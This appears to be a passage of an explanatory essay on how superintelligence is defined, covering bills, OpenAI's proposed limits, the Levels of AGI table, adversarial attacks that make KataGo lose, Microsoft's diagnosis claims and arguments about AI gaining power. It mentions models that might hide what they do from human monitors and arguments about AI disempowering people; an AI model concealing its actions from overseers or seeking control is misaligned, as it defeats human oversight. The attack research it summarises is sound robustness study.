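| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | "Human" performance | Equal or better | Most domains or tasks | Long-term autonomy, and potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control |
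| Sanders and Casar's summary | "Human" performance | Equal or better | A broad range of domains or tasks | None, and the ability to disempower humanity is enough by itself |

Small differences in wording change what these definitions cover. A system that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks but did very badly at the rest would meet the press release's definition but not the statement's. Both bills include systems that only match people, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. They also cover any AI that someone could "easily" modify to have the listed abilities, so a developer could not avoid the definition just by switching a feature off.

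Hawley and Blumenthal's definition can be vague because no company's duties depend on it. Their bill would require developers to submit models to government testing if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The testing programme would use the definition of superintelligence only to decide what to watch for, so that it can advise Congress on how to respond.

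The definition matters much more in Sanders and Casar's proposal, which would create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary doesn't specify which humans a system must match, so a prosecutor could choose a typical person. The AI models that Aguirre considered human-competitive in 2024 might then already be illegal. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the definition as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which would exclude systems that only match people. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders presented the proposal as a way to stop companies "building machines humans cannot control", which is a third standard.

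There is a good argument for setting a legal threshold low. A ban that took effect only when a system could outperform all of humanity would be useless if nobody could enforce it by then. But it would be clearer to ban AGI, or some level between AGI and superintelligence, under its own name. Otherwise people may support a ban on machines far beyond human ability without realising that it also covers machines about as capable as themselves.

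### Three verdicts on one system

Suppose a company builds an AI that clearly outperforms the best expert at nearly every task one person could finish in a month. It diagnoses illnesses, drafts treaties and writes novels better than anyone alive. On longer projects it loses track of its work, and its copies coordinate badly, so a laboratory with thousands of scientists would beat it at developing a vaccine from scratch. It works only when given a task, and its developer has no easy way to change any of this.

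Under Sanders and Casar's summary, the system is a superintelligence and the company has committed a crime. The system outperforms people across a broad range of tasks, and the summary does not require it to outperform a laboratory.

The Statement on Superintelligence does not make clear whether "all humans" means each person separately or all people working together. The system probably qualifies under the first reading, but the laboratory's vaccine counts against it under the second. The signatories may not agree on which they meant.

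The system is not an ASI by Genewein and colleagues' definition, because a large group of experts would do better on the many important tasks that take longer than a month.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would also exclude this system, but for a different reason. The system can't work autonomously for long or modify itself. If its developer later gave it both abilities, the bill's definition would cover it even if large laboratories could still beat it. People can therefore agree on everything such a system can do and keep disagreeing about whether it is superintelligent.

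### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argued, as quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what people want, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Labs would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

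Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure but don't set a number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they also don't say who would check that labs obeyed or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on the post, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

This criticism is strongest against the part of the proposal that ties the limits to human ability. In a statement quoted by Landymore, Altman says the limits can rise as confidence in safety grows and "as human capabilities grow". Suppose labs agree that no AI may score more than twice as high as people on some test. People score 100, so the limit is 200. With help from AI, people then reach 150, and the limit rises to 300. Better AI helps them reach 200, and the limit rises to 400. Each advance in AI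 would help justify the next. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing human technology at its 2010 level.

Labs could also avoid it by testing people without AI assistance, though unaided human ability changes so slowly that it would hardly raise the limits. The requirement for safeguards would still restrain labs if someone enforced it, but the restraint would then come from the safety tests, and the comparison with people would add little.

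Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This human standard differs from the others because people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. The threshold could therefore be well above the point where AI outperforms every expert, or well below it if less capable models learn to hide what they are doing.

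## Narrow systems that outperform people

The chess program Stockfish would almost certainly beat any team of grandmasters, however large and well coordinated, but it can only play chess. Definitions of superintelligence exclude it by requiring ability in many areas, so they need a way to tell narrow systems from general ones.

### The Levels of AGI table

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. It measures performance against people who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's English writing only with that of fluent adults. A narrow system has a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

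| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, which passes small tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
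| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this cell is artificial superintelligence) |

The bottom row separates superhuman performance from superintelligence. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure better than the world's top scientists, which puts it at Level 5, but in the narrow column. It can't decide which protein is worth studying or plan an experiment to check its prediction.

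Deep Blue, which played only chess, and AlphaGo, which played only Go, are a level lower, although each beat a world-class champion. One possible reason for the lower placement is that Garry Kasparov won a game in his 1997 match against Deep Blue, and Lee Sedol won one against AlphaGo in 2016. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate.

A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so on performance alone it belongs beside AlphaFold. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they don't consider it AI, which is hard to reconcile with their own principle that definitions should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. A better reason to rank it low is that it can't work out which calculation a problem requires, so a person has to do that first.

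A system must reach the stated level on most cognitive tasks to earn a general rating. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say how many a system must pass, though they expect the proportion to be very high and probably below 100%. "Virtually all" in Bostrom's definition is imprecise in the same way. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the table with a taxonomy of the human abilities that a general system should match, because existing benchmarks don't cover them all.

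The table also has no column between narrow and general. Erler and Müller call Deep Blue narrower than AlphaZero, because AlphaZero plays Go and the Japanese game shogi as well as chess, but both are in the same column. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), this is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality instead of two.

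### Task count, transfer and dependence on people

On the simplest account, a system is narrow if it does only one kind of task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car couldn't make a legal chess move even if someone held the board up to its camera, and that the best chess program couldn't find its way to city hall.

However, a high count of tasks can be misleading. Suppose a developer bundles a thousand programs, each of which plays a different board game. The bundle performs a thousand tasks, but it couldn't play a new game that a child who knows three games could learn in an afternoon.

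The transfer account explains this difference. On this account, a system is narrow if its skills don't carry over to related tasks, a failing that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call brittleness. The bundle is therefore narrower than the child, even though it plays more games.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) gives a third account, based on how much a system depends on people to adapt it. Before training a model, developers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as its size and how quickly it learns. Kriuk estimates that a typical project involves at least fifty such choices and sometimes several hundred. He calls a system adaptive to the extent that it performs well on diverse tasks without people making these choices. He accepts that every current system still needs people to make some of them.

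The three accounts give different verdicts on language models:

| Account | What makes a system narrow | Verdict on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Task count | It does few tasks | General |
| Transfer | Its skills don't carry over to new tasks | Partly general, but hard to test |
| Dependence on people | People must adapt it when the context changes | Still narrow, according to Kriuk |

Even Kriuk agrees that language models can do a very wide range of work, from poetry to law to fixing programs. They also do many tasks they weren't explicitly trained for, which suggests transfer. But their training data is so large that researchers often can't tell whether a task is new to a model or resembles thousands of its training examples.

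Kriuk gives two reasons for calling these models narrow. People still word the prompts, choose data for further training and decide which documents a model should consult, so he says the human has been "moved, not removed". A model also can't change its own structure to suit a problem. It remains a huge neural network even when a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) would work better. Kriuk concludes that making models larger turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence".

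The structural requirement is too strict, because a doctor can write down a decision tree and follow it without their brain turning into one. A language model that can write and run programs can do much the same. Careful prompting is also weak evidence of narrowness, since people word requests to human colleagues carefully too.

Kriuk's account is more useful for understanding what happens after a system is in use. When a tax law changes, a good accountant notices, reads the new law and applies it from then on. A model that relies on its training will keep applying the old law until somebody retrains it or gives it the new text. A model that can find the new law by itself and keep applying it depends on people much less. A practical test of narrowness could therefore change the rules partway through a job and record whether the system adapts by itself or needs people to update it.

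### A novice-level program that beats KataGo

All three accounts assume that a narrow system is at least dependable at its own task. Experiments with the board game Go cast doubt on this. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture their opponent's stones by surrounding them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and a search to look ahead. The search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before each move.

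The researchers trained an opponent by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't see the network's internal settings. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules in use. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness. The new attacker makes a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, often until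 one move before the capture. A person who had played for only a few months might see how to save the ring.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the ring attacker |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

With 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps, but even with a billion visits per position, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost.

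The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points playing black and by 65.5 playing white. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

People can use the trick too. Another of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the same server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anybody.

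### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences. They examined later versions of KataGo that had trained on more ring positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it again. Finally, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network type caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence. The table gives their results. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by the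 research group FAR.AI.

| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences that used extra training worked well against attacks the program had already met. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, and new ones had more trouble but could still win. One of them, using less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

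Most of the new attackers still used a ring, but in a slightly different shape. People find all the shapes about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea, which is poor transfer within a single game. One attacker instead made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

### Average and worst-case performance

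KataGo is superhuman at Go if that means beating strong people who play normally, but not under a stricter definition that rules out weaknesses a person could exploit and a good human player would avoid. It doesn't literally meet Level 5's wording, better than all humans, because one researcher beat it almost every time. The same doubt applies to AlphaZero, which Morris and colleagues do place at Level 5. Wang and colleagues report that another team's attacker won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero using 800 visits.

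Worst-case performance can be an unfair standard. Go is too complex for perfect play, so every player has weaknesses. Nobody has trained a program on millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, but such a program might find embarrassing mistakes.

But a human champion who had lost two rings would watch for the third, while KataGo makes the same mistake until somebody retrains it. So its weakness comes partly from the lack of continual learning that also limits today's general models. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is learning to beat it.

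They also offer a fairer standard, under which nobody should be able to make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. This allows for weaknesses that people share. None of the defended programs met it.

Whether average or worst-case performance matters more depends on the domain. Nobody chooses proteins to fool AlphaFold, so its average accuracy on the proteins that biologists study is a sensible measure. In computer security, negotiation and war, opponents look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. An AI that wrote excellent treaties on average, but that any junior diplomat could trick into giving up territory, would not greatly exceed people at diplomacy. Since "virtually all domains" includes some with determined opponents, a superintelligence would need good worst-case performance in those.

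Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so their result is a reason to test other superhuman systems for similar weaknesses.

### Mathematics and savant systems

Today's strongest AI models are hard to classify for a different reason: they are broad but very uneven. When Morris and colleagues rated language models as "Emerging" in 2023, they gave mathematics as an example of a weak subject. Landymore reported that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026.

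Mathematics is much broader than chess. It has no fixed list of moves, and a proof may combine ideas from areas that seemed unrelated. A system that proves famous conjectures therefore isn't narrow in the way Deep Blue was. But as in chess, a computer can check the result, so developers can reward correct answers millions of times. Proving a famous conjecture is excellent evidence of mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence of ability in fields where nobody can check answers reliably.

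Such a model needs more than one rating in the Levels of AGI table. It might be superhuman at proving theorems and still receive a much lower general rating, because that rating depends on performance across most tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023 as competent narrow AI for short essays and simple code, but as emerging AGI overall. They recommended that developers publish the full mix of levels for each model.

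The philosopher Susan Schneider calls these uneven systems "savant systems" because they are superhuman in at least one ability and below the normal human level in others. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2026) describes AI as escalating from savant-level language models to superintelligences, and uses "hyperintelligent" for both. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, Schneider contrasts savant systems with "strict AGI", which would be indistinguishable from a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. Developers would have to make a savant system worse at some things to turn it into a strict AGI.

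This is a good reason not to treat human-like AI as a necessary step towards superintelligence. A savant system could become superintelligent by losing its weaknesses one at a time while staying far ahead of people in other areas. It would never resemble an ordinary person along the way, so anyone waiting for human-like AI as a warning would miss the change.

Schneider's category is very wide, however. It includes a model that is worse than people only at judging wine, as well as one that is superhuman at mathematics and hopeless at half of all professions. The label marks a system as uneven but doesn't indicate how close it is to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a system would leave the category once it had no "significant" deficits compared with people, but somebody would again have to decide which deficits matter. They prefer to call AI "strange intelligence", and note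 that many autistic people object to the idea of savant syndrome, from which the term "savant system" comes.

### The argument that humans are specialised too

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reject the assumption that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people's intelligence seems general to them only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do.

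The main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. He is bad at chess compared with a good chess program. Such a program isn't especially hard to write, so playing chess well isn't very difficult, and Carlsen seems brilliant only because other people are even worse.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people don't have enough of any of these.

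They are right about this, but their conclusion that human-based definitions of general intelligence contradict themselves doesn't follow. "General" rarely means "without exception". A general store doesn't sell everything, but it is still more general than a shoe shop. People can likewise be general compared with Deep Blue even if they are specialised compared with every possible mind. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is even less open to this objection, because it doesn't require people to be general, only that a system greatly exceed them in the domains of interest.

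Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialised systems will outperform general ones. With limited energy and compute, a system that concentrates on one task should do better than one that spreads its resources over many unrelated tasks. This is plausible for chess and protein folding, but less convincing where tasks share skills, because a lawyer who learns statistics may become better at law. Experiments would have to establish how much specialisation helps, and the answer may differ from field to field.

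They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal, meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. The proposal replaces the word "general" but keeps much of the idea behind superintelligence. A single system of this kind that learned and retained all the important tasks would probably meet Bostrom's definition too.

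### General work from narrow services

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler raised a different challenge to the distinction between narrow and general AI. He argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited task, instead of one general agent. One service might diagnose illnesses, another might draft contracts, and others would develop new services as needed. Together, the services could do general work, although no single one would be general or have long-term goals of its own.

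Narrow parts can make up a general system. Mechanical Turk's software does little more than pass tasks to suitable workers, yet Morris and colleagues classify the system as general because of what the workers can do. It would be just as general if AI services replaced the workers and did every task at least as well. Similarly, a brain is general even though no single neuron can play chess or read a contract.

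Drexler's argument depends on the collection being able to develop new services. Without that ability, it would be a larger version of the bundle of board games, limited to the tasks on its list. If people had to build each new service, the collection would also remain narrow by Kriuk's standard. If it could recognise an unfamiliar task, build a service for it and check the result, it would be hard to deny that the whole was general.

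Bostrom's definition would allow such a collection of services to be superintelligent, since he counts a system of many smaller intellects as one possible form. He excludes companies because they do worse than one person at things like conversation, but that reason may not apply to services that respond in a second. Work that crosses several specialities is a harder problem. In a disarmament treaty, the wording of a clause may depend on what an inspector's instruments can detect, and a drafting service and a physics service that exchange only finished results might both miss a conflict between the two. Testing the services one at a time would not reveal this, so a fair test would have to give the whole collection long projects that need several kinds of expertise at once.

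## Arguments that switch between narrow and general intelligence

A fair test of general ability requires long projects and many kinds of expertise, whereas a benchmark result is quick to get and easy to report. People who want to judge a system's general ability therefore often have only its score on a single task. Because people use "intelligence" to mean both skill at one task and general ability, it is easy to treat that score as a measure of general ability.

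### The motte and the bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named one form of this mistake after the motte-and-bailey castle in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005). Such a castle had a stone tower on a mound, the motte, and a larger area of land around it, the bailey, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. People wanted to live in the bailey but couldn't hold it against a serious attack, so they retreated to the dark, damp motte until the attackers gave up. In an argument, the bailey is an exciting claim that its supporters can't defend well, and the motte is a dull claim that they can.

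One of Shackel's examples is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth is "already power". Foucault also wrote that "truth" should be understood as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. The first claim is radical if "truth" has its ordinary meaning, but under Foucault's definition it means only that power affects which statements institutions produce, which few people would deny. When Shackel replaced each "truth" in Foucault's text with this definition, the passage became a set of "rather mundane observations about social institutions".

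Plain equivocation occurs within a single argument, when a word means one thing in a premise and another in the conclusion. A motte and bailey develops over time, as people move between two positions depending on how strongly others object. In a later post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, Shackel explains that it is a doctrine, not a fallacy, and that no word has to change its meaning. The crudest fallacy it makes possible is "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which someone presents arguments for the dull claim as if they supported the exciting one. When a doctrine has many supporters, one may defend the motte while another occupies the bailey. Shackel thinks it is fair to criticise them for this if both say they hold the same doctrine.

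People who honestly revise a claim also move from a bold position to a modest one, but they don't go back. Suppose a researcher calls a program superintelligent, hears an objection and says instead that it diagnoses illnesses better than doctors. This is an honest correction if the researcher also withdraws any conclusions that depended on the program being superintelligent. It becomes a motte and bailey if the researcher calls the program superintelligent again in the next interview. A single exchange is therefore rarely enough to tell the two apart.

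### Replacing the word with the measured ability

In arguments about AI, the motte is usually "this system beats people at task T". The bailey is "this system is more intelligent than people", which suggests a great deal about planning, judgement and power. The full argument runs like this:

1. The system beats people at task T.
2. Being better at task T means being more intelligent.
3. Therefore the system is more intelligent than people.
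4. More intelligent beings plan better, judge better and tend to get their way.
5. Therefore the system will plan better than people, judge better and tend to get its way.

If someone objects to step 3, the speaker can fall back on step 1, which is true, and return to step 5 later.

Shackel's crossing-out can be used as a test by replacing "intelligent" with the ability that somebody measured, then checking whether the steps are still true and the conclusion still follows. For the chess program Stockfish, step 4 becomes "beings that are better at chess plan better, judge better and tend to get their way". This is obviously false of Stockfish and only partly true of people. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, mentions that the former world champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is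 very high but probably lower than some professors at any local university would score.

An argument that fails the test is missing a premise, but its conclusion may still be true. Sometimes the premise is easy to supply. For example, a driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and infers that they can drive safely on roads they haven't seen. This is reasonable because we have long experience of how people drive after passing a driving test. Someone arguing about AI needs similar evidence that systems that do well at task T also do well at whatever the conclusion is about.

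### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

In June 2025 Microsoft announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) that an AI system had diagnosed difficult cases more than four times as accurately as experienced doctors. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, called this "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*).

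*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies the answers. If the original doctors never ordered a particular test, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The researchers also added up what the visits and tests would have cost.

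Microsoft's MAI-DxO system makes an ordinary language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading one, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, without the panel, suspected antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

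| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the figures for AI cover all 304. This difference didn't favor the AI systems, which tended to do slightly better on the recent cases. Even the best doctor, at 41%, did worse than GPT-4o.

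The doctors, however, couldn't use search engines or other online sources, because the answers are published online, and they had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that these resources define modern medical practice, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. All 21 were primary care doctors or hospital generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. Every patient in the study was seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

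Microsoft has since run a fairer comparison, published in the journal *Science* on October 22, 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). This time the generalists had reference materials and were right in 36% of cases, against 83% for MAI-DxO, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The comparison still included no specialists or teams of doctors. The system's lead shrank from more than four times to 2.3 times, while the title of Microsoft's announcement went from "the path to" to "building" (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026).

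Microsoft tested one ability, diagnosing hard published cases from text, and its system was much more accurate than generalists working alone. This is impressive, and could matter a great deal in places with no specialists. But it doesn't support King and Nori's larger claim, in the 2025 announcement, that AI's clinical reasoning exceeds that of "any individual physician" in many respects. Nobody checked whether a rheumatologist might beat the system on rheumatology cases.

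Besides diagnosis, medicine includes choosing treatments, examining patients and knowing when to do nothing. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a supplement to a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compared AI with doctors, and the AI did better in all of them. Most of the studies used simulated patients or tidy written cases. In a test on 76 real emergency cases, the AI's lead was smaller, at 67.1% to 55.3%. The supplement also describes NOHARM, a 2025 benchmark built from real requests for a specialist's advice. Recommendations from the 31 language models it covered could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The models' safety scores correlated only moderately with their scores on tests of medical knowledge, so showing that a model is good at diagnosis isn't enough to show that it is good at medicine.

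Microsoft acknowledged these limits. King and Nori wrote that the system needed testing on everyday illnesses and that doctors' work is much broader than diagnosis. But a reader who saw only the title wouldn't know this, and qualifications tend to disappear as a story spreads. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) compares the system with "real doctors" in its headline, while its summary uses the more careful phrases "generalist physicians" and "controlled simulation conditions".

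"Medical superintelligence" could be a good name for a goal if the company defined what would count as reaching it. Reis-Filho and Chang, who write about AI in biomedicine, do so for "biomedical superintelligence", which they explicitly present as a domain-specific term for a system that generates new biomedical knowledge.

### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a public letter in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and that his company wanted to give everyone a personal one. He said it would know its owner well and help the owner pursue their goals, make things and be a better friend, perhaps through glasses that capture what the owner sees.

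Zuckerberg's letter didn't report a measured ability that could replace the word "superintelligence", and "personal" describes who would own the system rather than how capable it would be. If "superintelligence" means a very good assistant, the letter plausibly describes a future product. If it has Bostrom's meaning, the letter is about a system far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and help with friendships would be among the least important things about it. Zuckerberg acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, which suggests the stronger meaning.

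### From test scores to dominance

People who warn about AI can make the same switch. Some note that each new model scores higher in mathematics and programming, and carelessly conclude that AI is becoming more intelligent than people. They then argue that more intelligent species dominate less intelligent ones, as people dominate chimpanzees, so AI will dominate people.

The argument seems to work only because the word "intelligent" changes its meaning halfway through. If it means scoring well in mathematics and programming, the scores do show that AI is becoming more intelligent. But people were far more widespread than chimpanzees long before anyone could write a program, so the comparison with chimpanzees must be about something else. If "intelligent" means being able to achieve goals of all kinds, the comparison makes sense, but the scores don't establish that AI is ahead.

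In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes running into this problem when he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power. He could have defined it as skill with abstract concepts, but the most powerful people aren't the best at that. In his view, power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

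Patel gives up his first definition too easily. A president achieves more than other people partly because of the office, just as a chess player who starts with an extra queen wins more games. To compare two agents' ability, one has to give them the same starting position. Legg and Hutter's measure does this by placing every agent in the same environments. Stalin might have been only modestly successful in most of the lives he could have been born into. On this reading, intelligence is one cause of power rather than power itself.

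Intelligence may still be an important cause of power, since a trait can matter greatly even if the most powerful people don't have the most of it. One of Patel's readers made this point by asking whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. Another reader imagined thousands of cooperating copies of an AI that combined a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social skills. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* distinguishes what makes one person powerful, in a world already arranged around human needs, from what made the human species powerful. The comparison with chimpanzees concerns the species, while Trump and Stalin are examples of individuals.

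*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the charge more systematically. They point out that modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of knowledge and tools. They recommend removing "intelligence" and "superintelligence" from the argument about risk. The argument then has two steps, in which AI systems become more capable and their capabilities give them so much power that people lose control. They accept that capabilities may keep growing, but they think people can prevent the second step, for example by giving each system only the permissions it needs.

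Human history shows that intelligence doesn't turn into power automatically or quickly. It doesn't show that intelligence was unimportant, since chimpanzees had just as long and developed no comparable technology. An AI would also start with all the knowledge and tools that people slowly accumulated. If power depends on authority and trust, an AI could gain it without outwitting anyone, because companies and governments might hand it over to save money. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everybody else by ordinary commercial means.

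The more careful people on the other side accept part of the criticism. On the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power and that AI could run into bottlenecks. They reply that there is no reason for those bottlenecks to lie close to human ability. Their case requires AI to become much better than people at enough of the things that win conflicts, such as research, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, but it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence.

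A risk argument in this form passes the test, because researchers can measure each ability separately and the argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". Its supporters still have to show that AI systems will gain these abilities and that people will fail to contain those systems. A rising score in mathematics is some evidence about research ability, less about persuasion, and very little about whether people will give an AI control of anything.

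### Sceptics who make the switch in reverse

Some sceptics claim that a system isn't intelligent (the bailey), so nobody need take its abilities seriously. When someone mentions a theorem that the system has proved, these sceptics retreat to the true claim that it makes mistakes no person would make (the motte).

The Go program KataGo falls for a trick that a novice might see through. If "intelligent" means able to beat professionals at Go, this doesn't show that KataGo isn't intelligent, because it can beat them. Similarly, a model's failure on an easy puzzle doesn't show that it can't find security holes in Linux, since models have found nearly a thousand of them.

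The argument would also apply to people. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly writes that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. A person who forgets where they left their keys fails at something a squirrel does well, but it would be odd to conclude that people aren't intelligent.

Sceptics can make a sound argument from a system's failure at one task if they limit their conclusion to that task. If a system often makes a certain mistake when it reads contracts, people shouldn't rely on it to read contracts, however many theorems it has proved. Sceptics can draw a broader conclusion by showing that whatever causes the mistake also affects other work. Someone who cites success at one task as a sign of general ability would need the same kind of evidence.

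### Is the word itself at fault?

Some critics would blame the vocabulary for all of this. Kelly goes too far when he calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. A system that was better than people in every dimension would clearly be smarter than they are. Kelly also relies on such comparisons when he asks whether people might already be at the maximum level of intelligence.

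Kelly's objection to "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress, is much stronger. He argues that no amount of thought about existing papers will reveal how cells age, because experiments on living things take months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. An argument that a superintelligent system will soon cure ageing therefore needs a premise about experiments as well as one about thinking. Kelly may understate how much we could learn by analysing existing data better, but he accepts that AI can speed up science.

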